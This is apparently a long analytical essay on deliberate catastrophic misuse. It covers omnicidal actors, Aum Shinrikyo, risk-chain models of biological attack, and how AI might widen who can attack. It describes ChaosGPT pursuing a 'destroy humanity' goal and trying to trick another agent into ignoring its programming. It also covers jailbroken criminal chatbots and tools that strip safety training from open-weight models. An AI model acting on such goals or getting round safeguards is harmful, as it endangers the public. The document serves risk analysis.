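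To find out who is left, Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, asks who would push a "doomsday button" if every citizen had one. Anyone who deliberately used it to cause human extinction would have to accept their own death and want everyone else to die. Torres describes five types of agent that might cause an existential catastrophe on purpose, some of which would want to end civilisation without killing everyone:

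- **Superintelligent AI systems** might have goals that conflict with human survival, which is usually a case of misalignment, not misuse.
- **Idiosyncratic actors** have private grievances. Torres's main example is the two teenagers who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999. Their propane bombs failed, but could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria.
- **Ecoterrorists** might want to save the biosphere by removing people or industry. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted to bring down technological civilisation but did not seek human extinction.
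- **Religious terrorists** may believe that the world must be destroyed to be saved.
- **Rogue states** are unlikely to seek extinction, but Torres thinks one might impose a permanent global tyranny.

Torres considers idiosyncratic actors especially worrying because they may outnumber every other type. Torres may well be right about the numbers, but the argument relies on guesses about what particular killers would have done with a more powerful weapon.

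 A student who wants to kill classmates need not want to kill strangers on other continents.

Torres found no notable group that wanted both its own death and everyone else's. The 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult who died in 1997 killed only themselves, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo expected its members to survive the war it hoped to start. But Bostrom's argument does not require anyone to seek extinction. He defines devastation as beginning at about 1.2 billion deaths, and a group that expects to survive and rebuild might welcome that. Kallenborn and Ackerman give the example of RISE, a radical environmental group that wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small group it considered enlightened. Torres (2023) later added a classification by aim in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, separating extinction from killing a large part of the population,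 destroying civilisation and provoking a global war.

Kallenborn and Ackerman give a better reason to think the pool is small. One person may want the world to end for any private reason, but an attack on that scale currently takes at least several people, and in most cases all of them must want it. The group therefore needs a shared ideology, and few ideologies call for mass death. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider three plausible: beliefs that a corrupt world must be destroyed to make way for a better one, extreme environmentalism, and a strong form of negative utilitarianism, the view that morality is about minimising suffering. They know of no violent group that has adopted the last. They conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term.

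### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Aum Shinrikyo came closest to combining a wish for mass death with a serious attempt to cause it. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult had to bring on the apocalypse. After he failed to win a seat in Japan's parliament, the cult sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as a device to cause earthquakes.

Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* lists three attacks that the cult Aum Shinrikyo carried out with the nerve agent sarin in about a year. In March 1994 the cult tried to kill the leader of a rival sect, but the sprayer malfunctioned and contaminated its operators. In June the cult killed seven people in the town of Matsumoto. On March 20, 1995, it released sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500.

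According to Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, the cult had impressive resources, dedicated staff and strong motivation, but still could not make a biological weapon capable of mass casualties. Rosenau takes this as evidence that such weapons are harder to make than many people had alleged. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of the cult, explained the difference between its chemical and biological programmes in remarks reported in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He said a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel".

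Aum's history suggests that persistence can make up for disorganisation, though it also seems to support another objection, that people who want to end the world are too disorganised to do it. According to Fox News, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) describes often bumbling work but finds that persistence was the key to the cult's success with sarin. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, likewise concludes that repeated failure did not dissuade the cult. An attacker with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, if nothing stops the series. Each failure takes time and risks discovery, so persistence helps only where the police are slow. In Aum's case, almost nine months passed between the deaths in Matsumoto and the attack in Tokyo.

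Bleek counts only one other known non-state effort of this kind, the anthrax letters of 2001. Someone posted anthrax bacteria to American media organisations and to Congress, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. The sender had the biological skill that Aum lacked, but apparently did not share Aum's wish for mass death, since some of the letters advised taking penicillin.

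Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, and NTI, a nonprofit organisation concerned with weapons of mass destruction, treats Aum as a key data point for that reason. The absence of worse attacks is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose all 180,000 scientists in Sotos's count had been able to end civilisation throughout those eight years, and none had tried. That would be 1.44 million person-years without an attempt. Even if p were 2 in a million per year, 20 times the value used in the table, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no attempts. Since far fewer than 180,000 people had the ability, if anyone did, the real record constrains p even less.

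### Whether mass destruction can become easy

The first premise requires only a few people who want mass destruction, and the record makes it likely that they exist. The second premise is more doubtful because no known weapon fits it. In a 2018 blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson notes that many people in the technology industry say small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or computer hacking. He had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms.

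The post cites two people who had looked for a trend in the damage that small actors do. The writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone living 200 or 2,000 years earlier. In 2018, the researcher Anders Sandberg plotted an index of weapons' lethality and found that it rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. But per dollar, nuclear weapons were about as lethal as an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors.

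This is good evidence against mass destruction steadily becoming easier, but weaker evidence against a sudden jump, which Bostrom's example describes. In 1940, nobody could have foreseen Hiroshima from a chart of the largest explosion one aircraft could cause. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who knew a great deal about explosives, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. A per-dollar measure also assumes that attackers pay the full cost of a weapon, when they might steal a finished one.

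Nielsen argues that the hypothesis holds only if there are "recipes for ruin", which are instructions for causing immense destruction that are simple and cheap to follow and that governments can hardly control. Nuclear weapons are expensive, even though the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. Most people can't get them because the nuclear material is hard to obtain, and Nielsen sees no general reason why every destructive technology should have such an obstacle.

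Nielsen uses an imaginary planet to show that a world could be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it. The planet has an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would never have seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, and once the inhabitants understood the chemistry, one of them could start a fire that spread across the planet. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. The example shows how the hypothesis could be true somewhere, but does not make it more likely to be true on Earth.

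Nielsen thinks there is some force to the argument that if mass destruction were easy, it would already have happened by chance. But chance explores only a tiny part of what is physically possible, while someone who understands the science can search in the right place. Whether a recipe for mass destruction works also depends on the conditions where it is used. A germ that would devastate one population may be harmless to another with the right antibodies, and fire is far less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building codes.

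Nielsen doubts that anyone can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all the technologies that people might ever develop, together with the defences they would have at the time. Inventing a cheap doomsday weapon would refute the opposite view, which Nielsen calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, but doing so would be too dangerous to justify. People instead rely on intuitions from their own fields. Nielsen suspects that physicists find hidden dangers easier to believe in than economists do, because physicists have seen simple rules produce nuclear chain reactions.

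### Defence, policing and the remedy

Technology also improves defence. Vaccines, filters and better detection could let authorities contain attacks that would once have been devastating. In the formula, each improvement reduces N, the number of people who can still cause devastation. An optimist might expect a defence against any new weapon to follow soon.

Sotos replies that defenders may face a long series of different attacks, each of which needs its own defence. If there were a million possible attacks and each took a year to counter, some attack would be available for a million years. Sotos adds that a defence must be in use, not merely invented. Unless people are vaccinated beforehand, someone has to detect the outbreak, identify the germ, and then develop, test, manufacture and distribute a remedy before the disease takes hold, and leaders have to make decisions in time.

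These replies show that defence could fail, but not that it will. Sotos calls them speculative, and the million-year example assumes that defenders answer attacks one at a time. A general measure, such as clean indoor air, could work against many germs at once. The argument holds only if attackers stay ahead long enough for someone to exploit the gap, though with a large N even a short gap could be dangerous.

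Policing faces a similar problem of scale. With 100 million capable people and ten attempts a year, a police force that stopped 99% of them would still leave a 10% chance each year that one succeeded. To reduce that chance to 0.1%, it would have to stop 9,999 of every 10,000 attempts. Bostrom therefore concludes that a world with a type-1 vulnerability would need extremely effective preventive policing, and in some cases strong global governance so that no state could opt out.

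Bostrom and van der Merwe illustrate this with a "high-tech panopticon" in which every citizen wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Computers examine the recordings and pass anything suspicious to an official, who can send a police unit. Bostrom and van der Merwe acknowledge that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world authority could become a single point of failure. But they doubt that governments could safely wait until the danger was obvious. A research group might publish a new technique, and a blogger might explain its destructive use two days later, while a surveillance system would take years to build.

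Hanson mainly criticizes this remedy of stronger governance. Bostrom wrote almost nothing about its potential downsides in his original paper, on the grounds that they were already well known. Hanson replies that someone looking for new benefits of stronger governance should look equally hard for new dangers. Lawyers warn that extreme cases make bad law. There are also unlikely but terrible scenarios on both sides, including some caused by a powerful government. Hanson also thinks existing institutions handle extreme scenarios badly, and would rather improve their general competence first.

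This does not refute the vulnerable world hypothesis, since the world could be vulnerable even if the proposed remedy is dangerous. But it does affect how people should respond to a hypothesis that nobody can test. If the chance of a type-1 vulnerability is small, a permanent surveillance state might be the greater risk. Nielsen hopes to avoid choosing between these risks through "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic plots while guaranteeing people's liberties. Nielsen offers no design, but notes that there are obvious improvements to try because most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight.

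### Where AI enters the argument

AI mainly affects the second premise, because it could increase the number of people able to carry out an attack. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* shows how strongly the result depends on that number. By its count, 2,755 people and families could afford a civilisation-ending plague that cost $1 billion to make. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of releasing it, the median survival time would be 251 years, compared with 3.8 years for the 180,000 scientists. If such a plague were possible, an AI system that replaced expensive experts with cheap advice would move the median from 251 years towards 3.8.

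A chatbot with 100 million users adds to N only those who could get past its safeguards, obtain the materials, do the practical work and avoid the police. Aum could pay for equipment and staff but lacked the hands-on skill in growing bacteria that Danzig described. Experiments are needed to find out how much AI helps with that kind of skill.

AI agents could also weaken the protection that Kallenborn and Ackerman see in attackers' need for a group. A lone attacker who can hand a team's work to software does not have to find accomplices who want the same thing, or risk one of them informing the police. So far this is easier to imagine for computer intrusion, where Anthropic's models broke into real systems by themselves, than for physical work in a laboratory.

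Defenders can also use AI. Bostrom and van der Merwe's panopticon relies on it to interpret the recordings, though cheaper monitoring would make oppression easier as well as effective policing. Nielsen expects a superintelligent system to discover phenomena nobody now suspects, which might include both recipes for ruin and defences against them. Nobody knows whether any such recipe exists or what the value of p is, and better AI systems would not by themselves reveal how many people would use one.

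## Whether many weak attackers or a few strong ones pose more risk

The formula for the chance of an attempt treats everyone who could attack as equally able. In practice, a state weapons laboratory is far more likely to complete an attack than a resentful student is, but there are many more resentful students. The right precautions depend on which group accounts for more of the risk. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* makes this point about publishing research. If the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, scientists can share easily discovered facts widely, because the attackers probably know them already or will work them out. Publishing even an easy fact can be risky when the likely attackers are many and unskilled, because most of them might never have found it. An AI model that explains textbook biology poses the same problem, since a state laboratory would learn nothing new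 from it but the student may learn a great deal.

### How the risk-chain model works

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a biological attack as a risk chain, a series of N steps that must all succeed before the attack causes harm. The model starts with an actor who already intends to attack. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024) uses a chain of five steps: planning the attack, acquiring the germ or toxin, producing it, turning it into a weapon and delivering it.

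Each actor has a level of power, x, which combines money, skill, staff and equipment. An actor of power x passes each step with probability

p(x) = 0.5 + 0.5 tanh(g(x − x₀)).

The function tanh rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, so p(x) rises from 0 to 1. An actor with power x₀ passes a step half the time, and g sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. The chance rises from 10% to 90% as power increases from 1.1/g below x₀ to 1.1/g above it. If the steps are independent, the chance of passing all N of them is p(x)^N.

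Sandberg and Nelson also assume that actors' power follows a power law, so the number of actors falls steeply as power rises. With an exponent of 2, for example, actors with ten times the power are 100 times rarer. Multiplying the number of actors at each power level by p(x)^N gives the expected number of successful attacks from that level.

Sandberg and Nelson found that if a biological attack occurs, a powerful actor probably carried it out, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps an attack requires falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest one is the main thing limiting who succeeds.

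A hypothetical example shows why the number of steps matters so much. Suppose 100,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of passing any given step, 10 strong actors each have a 90% chance, and everyone tries once.

| Steps | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 100 | 7.3 |

A weak actor has a 10% chance of passing each step and a strong actor has a 90% chance, so a strong actor is 9^N times as likely to complete all N steps. There are 10,000 weak actors for every strong one, so the weak group has more expected successes when 9^N is below 10,000, which is true for four steps or fewer.

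AI could shift this balance by making each step easier. If it raised the weak actors' chance of success at each of the six steps from 10% to 30%, their expected successes would rise from 0.1 to 73, because tripling the chance six times multiplies the total by 729. Even a 20% chance per step would give them slightly more expected successes than the strong actors. The strong actors have much less to gain, since perfect help at every step would raise their expected successes only from 5.3 to 10.

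Walsh's paper illustrates how modest gains at each step compound. It uses data from an OpenAI study in which 50 people with a chatbot and the internet, and another 50 with only the internet, wrote answers to five tasks that roughly match the five steps. Biosecurity experts scored the answers for accuracy from 0 to 10. Walsh treated the scores as chances of passing each step and ran 10,000 simulations, each multiplying random draws for the five steps. The average chance of completing the chain was 0.5% without the chatbot and 1.7% with it. Raising the chance of passing every step from about 35% to about 44% would produce the same result.

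Those percentages describe written plans, and Walsh acknowledges that planning an attack and carrying it out are different abilities. The OpenAI team also found no statistically significant difference between its groups, so the simulation may have multiplied random differences in the scores. The simulation does show that a tester who examines each step separately could dismiss five small gains that together more than triple the chance of success.

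AI could also remove steps from an attack. In June 2024, Walsh thought AI tools were not mature enough to replace a step reliably in a biological attack. AI tools can now do this in computer intrusions, as the break-ins by Anthropic's models showed. Attacks with fewer steps favour weak attackers, so weak attackers may become the greater risk in cyberattacks well before they do in biology. However, Murray and colleagues' estimates, most of them made by a language model, did not show AI consistently favouring weak attackers.

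The risk-chain model counts attacks without accounting for differences in the damage they do. When weak actors have 73 expected successes and strong ones have 5.3, the strong actors still cause more harm in total if each of their successful attacks does more than about 14 times as much damage as a weak actor's. A difference that large is plausible for a state or a large organisation, which could prepare several releases at once.

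### Whether one hard step keeps weak attackers out

*Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (Montague, 2023) argues that one step is so hard that it excludes weak attackers from the worst kind of biological attack, in which an engineered organism causes a global catastrophe. The organism would have to spread by itself over large areas and be new to the people defending against it. But whether a new organism spreads depends mostly on its surroundings, including its hosts' bodies and behaviour. The virus that causes COVID-19 has 25 genes, while its human hosts have about 27,000. It caused a pandemic largely because people passed it on without obvious symptoms, which nobody could have predicted from the virus's genes alone.

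The developer of a new organism would therefore have to test how it spreads, in the real world or a close imitation of it, and test it again after every design change. Montague estimates that this is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps. A realistic imitation is too expensive for a lone attacker, and testing in the open risks discovery. Montague also thinks that AI cannot remove the obstacle, because the developer lacks data about the outside world. Montague compares this to the equation Y = X + 7, which even a superintelligent system could not solve without more information about X or Y.

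Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson. Montague says they argued that biohackers and disgruntled graduate students, though each a very small threat, together make up most of the danger. In their abstract, Sandberg and Nelson conclude nearly the opposite. They expect the perpetrator to be powerful, and expect weak actors to pose the greater risk only when the chain of steps is short. They also state that actors are limited mainly by the hardest step, the same principle Montague relies on. The two papers therefore disagree less than Montague suggests. Montague adds a reason to believe that engineered pandemics involve an extremely hard step and that it will remain hard even with AI.

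How much protection this gives depends on how hard the obstacle is. A group's expected successes cannot exceed its number of attempts multiplied by its chance of passing the hardest step. If that chance were 1 in 10 million for each of the 100,000 weak actors, the group could expect at most 0.01 successes, even if an AI system got them through every other step. If it were 1 in 1,000, the limit would be 100 successes, and help with the other steps would matter a great deal. Montague's estimates of difficulty are judgements rather than measurements, and the paper acknowledges at the start that empirical data are lacking. AI might also make tests cheaper to design and interpret, even if it could not replace them.

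The argument also doesn't cover attacks with known germs, whose ability to spread is already established. Montague replies that doctors would recognise a known disease and often have vaccines, tests and treatments for it, so defenders could probably contain the outbreak. That makes a global catastrophe less likely, but a contained outbreak can still kill many people. The argument doesn't apply to cyberattacks either, because an attacker can test software cheaply and in private. Even if weak attackers can't start an engineered pandemic, they may therefore still be able to do serious harm in other ways.

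### Whether skill and the wish to kill go together

The risk-chain model takes the actor's intent as given, but Dario Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that people able to cause mass death have rarely wanted to. Someone who could make a plague probably has years of training, a disciplined personality and a career to lose. A disturbed person who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill and patience. Amodei fears that AI will give such people the ability without the training it used to require.

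Amodei draws on *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), in which the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would put mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups, because these technologies would require knowledge but no large facilities or rare materials. Aum Shinrikyo's failed biological weapons programme suggests that, in biology, knowledge alone has not been enough so far.

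Probability theory offers a way to express Amodei's argument. Let I be 1 for a person who wants to cause mass harm and 0 for anyone else, and let C be 1 for a person who could cause it and 0 for anyone else. The product IC is 1 only for a person with both the wish and the ability. Its average over a population, written E[IC], is the share of people who have both:

E[IC] = E[I]E[C] + Cov(I, C).

The covariance of intent and capability, Cov(I, C), is zero if the two are unrelated, negative if capable people are less likely than others to have the intent, and positive if they are more likely to. Suppose that in a population of 100 million, 100 people want to cause mass harm and 100,000 are able to. If intent and capability are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.1. If capable people are one-tenth as likely as the average person to want to cause mass harm, the negative covariance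 lowers the expected number by 0.09, to 0.01.

If an AI system then gave everyone the ability, the covariance would disappear, because C would be the same for everybody. All 100 people with the wish would be dangerous, which is a 10,000-fold increase. The larger number of able people accounts for a factor of 1,000, and the loss of the negative correlation for only a factor of 10. Amodei's argument is therefore mainly about how many people AI makes able to attack, unless skilled people are far more reluctant to kill than this example assumes.

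The covariance between intent and ability could even become positive. Safeguards limit an AI system's dangerous abilities to people who can get around them, and someone planning an attack has more reason to try than a curious student. If 1% of the population got access, and they were no more likely than anyone else to want to kill, the expected number of people with both the wish to kill and the ability would be 1. If people who want to kill were 20 times as likely as others to get access, that number would be close to 20.

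Some skilled people do want to kill. Ted Kaczynski had been a mathematics professor before he sent bombs, Aum had trained chemists, and the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters was a biodefence scientist. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), the letters contained phrases such as "Death to America" and made it seem that terrorists were now using weapons of mass destruction in the United States. They influenced President Bush's view of the threat after September 11. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an insider with access to highly secure laboratories, and a search for foreign terrorists would have missed him.

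These cases show that skilled people can want to kill, but they are little help in judging how strongly skill and the wish to kill are related. When an attack requires skill, every successful attacker will be skilled, however rare the wish is among skilled people. To estimate the covariance, a researcher would need to know what share of skilled people and what share of everyone else want to cause mass harm, including those who never tried, and nobody has these figures. The argument that scientists have more to lose is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly that few scientists have carried out such attacks, and few people of any kind have.

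In a passage that Axios quoted, Amodei says he would bet against biological attacks happening the moment they become widely possible. He worries instead about the total risk across millions of people and several years. Small chances add up at that scale, so a long quiet period at first would not be much reassurance.

### States, groups and malevolent leaders

Strong attackers can complete most of the steps in an attack, so the risk from them depends mainly on whether they want to attack. NTI (2024) argues that controls on materials or knowledge will probably not stop states from acquiring biological weapons, because many states have plenty of money and the same research serves both medicine and weapons. It therefore recommends working on states' incentives, which researchers have studied much less for biological weapons than for nuclear ones.

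Walsh reported in 2024 that the United States believed North Korea and Russia had active biological weapons programmes and was concerned about activities in China and Iran. But a state with a programme may not intend a mass attack. The think tank CNAS (2024) argued that states were unlikely to launch large biological attacks in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. It contrasted states with lone attackers, terrorists and apocalyptic groups, who have repeatedly tried to use biological weapons.

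The result of the risk-chain model can reverse if states are unlikely to attack. In the six-step example without AI, the ten strong actors have 5.3 expected successes if they all try. If each has only a 1% chance of trying, the figure falls to 0.05, below the weak actors' 0.1. Sandberg and Nelson's conclusion that the perpetrator would probably be powerful therefore does not hold if powerful actors are much less willing to attack than weak ones.

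States' willingness to use biological weapons could also change with the technology. Amodei, as quoted by Axios, warns that advances in biology may one day allow attacks on people of particular ancestries, which would add another motive for using them. That precision would weaken CNAS's argument that imprecision deters states. A state could also cause a disaster by accident, if a germ escaped from its weapons laboratory.

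Organised groups fall between states and individuals. Montague suggests that the most dangerous biological attacker may be an organisation large enough to pay for tests of how a germ spreads, small enough to avoid notice and malevolent enough to want a pandemic. Montague's examples are Aum and the Rajneesh movement, a religious group whose members contaminated salad bars in the United States with salmonella in 1984. Walsh uses a similar case, an attacker who wants to keep people from voting in a local election, to show that ability and damage depend on each other. A more dangerous strain would make more people seriously ill, but it would be harder to obtain and would probably bring a faster public health response. The Rajneesh attack also shows that a group can have the organisation for a biological attack without wanting mass death. A group that does want mass death can pool its members'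 skills, and the earlier RAND finding that large, concentrated groups tend to have both the will and the means suggests a positive covariance between intent and capability.

A single malevolent person can also be a strong attacker by leading a state. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits, such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao, were involved in some of the worst catastrophes in history. These leaders did not need technical skills because they could order others to carry out each step. Ruthless people may also be more likely to seek and win power. If so, the wish to harm and the ability to do it would be positively correlated among leaders, the reverse of what Amodei describes among scientists.

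Althaus and Baumann recommend developing hard-to-cheat tests for malevolent traits and using them to screen candidates for very powerful positions. This assumes that a leader's personality makes a large difference to events. Biographies are weak evidence for diagnosing a dead dictator, and mass killings under dictators also depended on ideology, war and thousands of willing officials. The need for willing officials limits what a leader can do. AI could weaken that limit by doing the officials' work, which is one way it might help someone seize power.

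### The dispute over lone attackers

*The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) argues that AI safety work focuses too much on a lone terrorist who makes a pandemic virus, and that this leaves the threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Rebecca Hersman formerly led the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson co-authored the risk-chain model.

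In 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, brought White House officials a container of test tubes with ingredients that, properly assembled, could cause a deadly pandemic. He said a chatbot had supplied the recipe. Because Casagrande was an expert, the demonstration provides little evidence of what a novice could have done with the same chatbot, though it may have helped draw attention to lone attackers.

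Hersman and Nelson also object to the focus on viruses. Chemical weapons, explosives and germs that do not spread from person to person each involve different technical steps, so testing whether a model helps with pandemics does not show whether it helps with these other weapons. They observe that some companies publish tests for pandemic risk without saying whether the same models could help with chemical or explosive attacks. Such attacks would kill fewer people but are more probable, and someone who uses AI to plan one may be practising for something worse. They think AI companies lack the classified intelligence needed to assess states and terrorist groups, while governments lack the companies' data on suspicious users. They therefore propose partnerships in which staff with security clearances would work with both kinds of information.

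Another specialist, Mauroni, endorses the article in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* and agrees that people fixate on AI-made pandemics and neglect more obvious threats.

AI developers still have good reason to test how much their models add to a lone novice's abilities. A state already has experts, so a chatbot may add little to what it can do. In the six-step example, raising the weak actors from 10% to 30% per step adds 73 expected successes, while raising the strong ones from 90% to 95% adds only 2. The strong actors would account for more of the added harm only if each of their attacks did over 36 times as much damage as a weak actor's. A state's attack might well do that, so the example does not justify ignoring states. But the group that poses most of the total risk may not be the group whose risk AI increases most. Governments need to know the total risk, and developers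 deciding whether to release a model also need to know how much it would increase that risk.

Studying different attackers separately is reasonable, provided that someone studies each kind. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, for example, models lone attackers with six parameters and leaves misuse by states to a separate analysis. Hersman and Nelson's criticism holds if researchers keep studying novices and nobody studies the other attackers.

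The contrast between novices and states also leaves out people in the middle. The biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange, in *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, argues that mid-tier actors are the real danger. The example supports this. If 1,000 people with some scientific training each had a 50% chance of passing each of the six steps, about 16 could be expected to succeed, more than in the weak and strong groups combined. If AI raised that chance to 70%, the expected number would rise by 102 to 118, from a group one-hundredth the size of the weak one. These figures apply only if all 1,000 want to attack, and very few would if Amodei is right about scientists.

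Moulange attributes the focus on novices partly to undergraduates being cheap and plentiful test subjects. Another reason is that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, built its risk thresholds around novices. Studies of mid-tier actors would need volunteers with laboratory experience, who are scarcer and more expensive to recruit.

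## People who build or alter AI systems to do harm

Malicious builders give an AI system a harmful goal or remove its limits, while malicious users direct a general system made for ordinary purposes, for instance by asking a chatbot to help with a fraud. The developer of a general system can refuse these users' requests, and monitor and close their accounts. Builders who run their own system escape these controls, but they have to supply more of the skill, money and computing power themselves.

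*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts dangerous systems by what made them dangerous and whether this happened before or after deployment. Before deployment, a designer can build a system to do harm, or an insider can sabotage it. Afterwards, someone can give a safe system harmful orders, lie to it or hack it. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which took this scheme as its starting point, gives the example of a person who uses a language model to write fake news. This person is a malicious user who does deliberate harm after deployment. A hacker who rewrites the goals of a finished system also acts after deployment, but changes the system itself, as a builder does.

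Yampolskiy considered AI made malevolent on purpose the most dangerous type, because its designer can include every flaw that other systems have by mistake. This means the worst deliberate design is at least as bad as the worst accident, but such designs may still be unlikely, and the people who want them may be unable to build them. Yampolskiy also expected off-the-shelf software with a "just add goals" design. Today's agents come close to that, so a user may need to write only a sentence to give one a harmful goal.

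Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, listed groups that might want a malevolent AI system, including armies, governments, corporations, criminals, doomsday cults and people who want to die. They also included people who deny that AI is risky and ignore caution, and unethical safety researchers who build a dangerous system to justify their funding. People in these last two groups may not want to harm anyone. They thought that secrecy and a lack of expert oversight would help a malicious builder, and they generally favoured open code because more people could find and fix its problems. But they conceded that open code might let people without much technical skill turn a safe system into a malevolent one, and they had no solution to this.

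### ChaosGPT

In April 2023 someone gave an AI agent called ChaosGPT goals that included destroying humanity, dominating the world and attaining immortality. ChaosGPT was a version of Auto-GPT, an open-source program that has a language model plan a task and carry it out step by step. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, it ran on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official interface and could browse the web, save files, run code and consult other agents.

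ChaosGPT searched for the most destructive weapon and found the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb. It then asked a second agent to research weapons. When that agent replied that it was focused only on peace, ChaosGPT tried to trick it into ignoring its programming, failed, and went back to searching. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* reported that ChaosGPT's total effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

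The person who gave ChaosGPT its extremely destructive goal may not have wanted any harm. They posted a video of the run on YouTube, which suggests a stunt. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* observed that ChaosGPT lacked the intelligence and the means to do damage. But if someone builds AI that can cause severe harm, only one person has to ask for it. With a capable enough agent, pranksters could set off a disaster, as could Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

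### WormGPT and its successors

People who sell criminal chatbots want money, and their customers want help with fraud and hacking. WormGPT, the best-known of these products, appeared in March 2023. Its creator shut it down that August after attention from the police and the press, according to Rapid7 (2026), and copycats have used the name ever since.

Most of these products are mainstream models sold under other names. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes one, advertised in February 2025, that ran on xAI's model Grok. Another, Xanthorox, costs $300 a month and supposedly runs on its makers' own machines, but Ciancaglini and Sancho report in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* strong signs that it passes requests to one or more mainstream models, such as Google's. At the end of 2025 they knew of no criminal group running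 a model it had developed itself. Training a competitive model is expensive, and it is cheaper to exploit one that a legitimate company has already trained.

The sellers are therefore builders in only a weak sense, and their products stop working if the company behind the model cuts them off. Their customers may not gain much either. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, collected 97,895 AI-related discussions from underground forums, posted between November 2022 and December 2025, and read about 3,200 of them closely. Many people asked for free access to WormGPT and similar tools, but hardly anyone described using them successfully. Those who did use AI mostly chose ordinary commercial products, whose safeguards seemed to hinder them. Unskilled members found ready-made attack scripts more useful than AI coding tools. They also valued the company of other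 hackers, which a chatbot does not provide.

Forum posts are better evidence about amateurs and small-time criminals than about states or organised crime, which the study did not cover. People who have found a profitable method also have reason to keep it quiet. Still, the study is good evidence that a menacing product name is a poor guide to what the product adds to a criminal's abilities.

### Altered open-weight models

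Open-weight models give builders the independence that sellers of criminal chatbots lack. Hugging Face is the main site for sharing these models, and 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted those on the site whose safety training someone had deliberately undone. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, it found 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies. People other than the original's producer made most of the copies, so deleting an original does not remove the model from circulation.

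Altering a model used to require specialist knowledge. Late in 2025 someone released a tool that automated the process, and the number of new original altered models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. The number of known producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Pistono and Yampolskiy worried that openness would let less skilled people convert safe systems into unsafe ones, and this has happened, at least for the removal of limits.

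An earlier count, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000 on the same site. The two totals overlap in time and use different definitions, so they can't be added together or compared to measure growth. Both count files, each of which may have thousands of users or none.

10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended an altered model. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious because they were designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve either legitimate or harmful ends, and more than a third of all the applications were general chatbots. People who alter models often have no particular victim in mind. Some dislike being refused, and some write fiction or test security. Those who foresee that criminals will use their work and publish it anyway are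 reckless.

Removing a model's refusals gives more people access to abilities the model already had, but does not by itself add new ones. About two in five of the models in the 10a Labs count were small enough to run easily on a laptop or a home graphics card, and models of that size are far weaker than the leading ones. But the November update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the strongest open-weight models less than a year behind closed models. It also noted that altered image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, so people are already using some altered models to do serious harm.

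### Reversing a drug-discovery model

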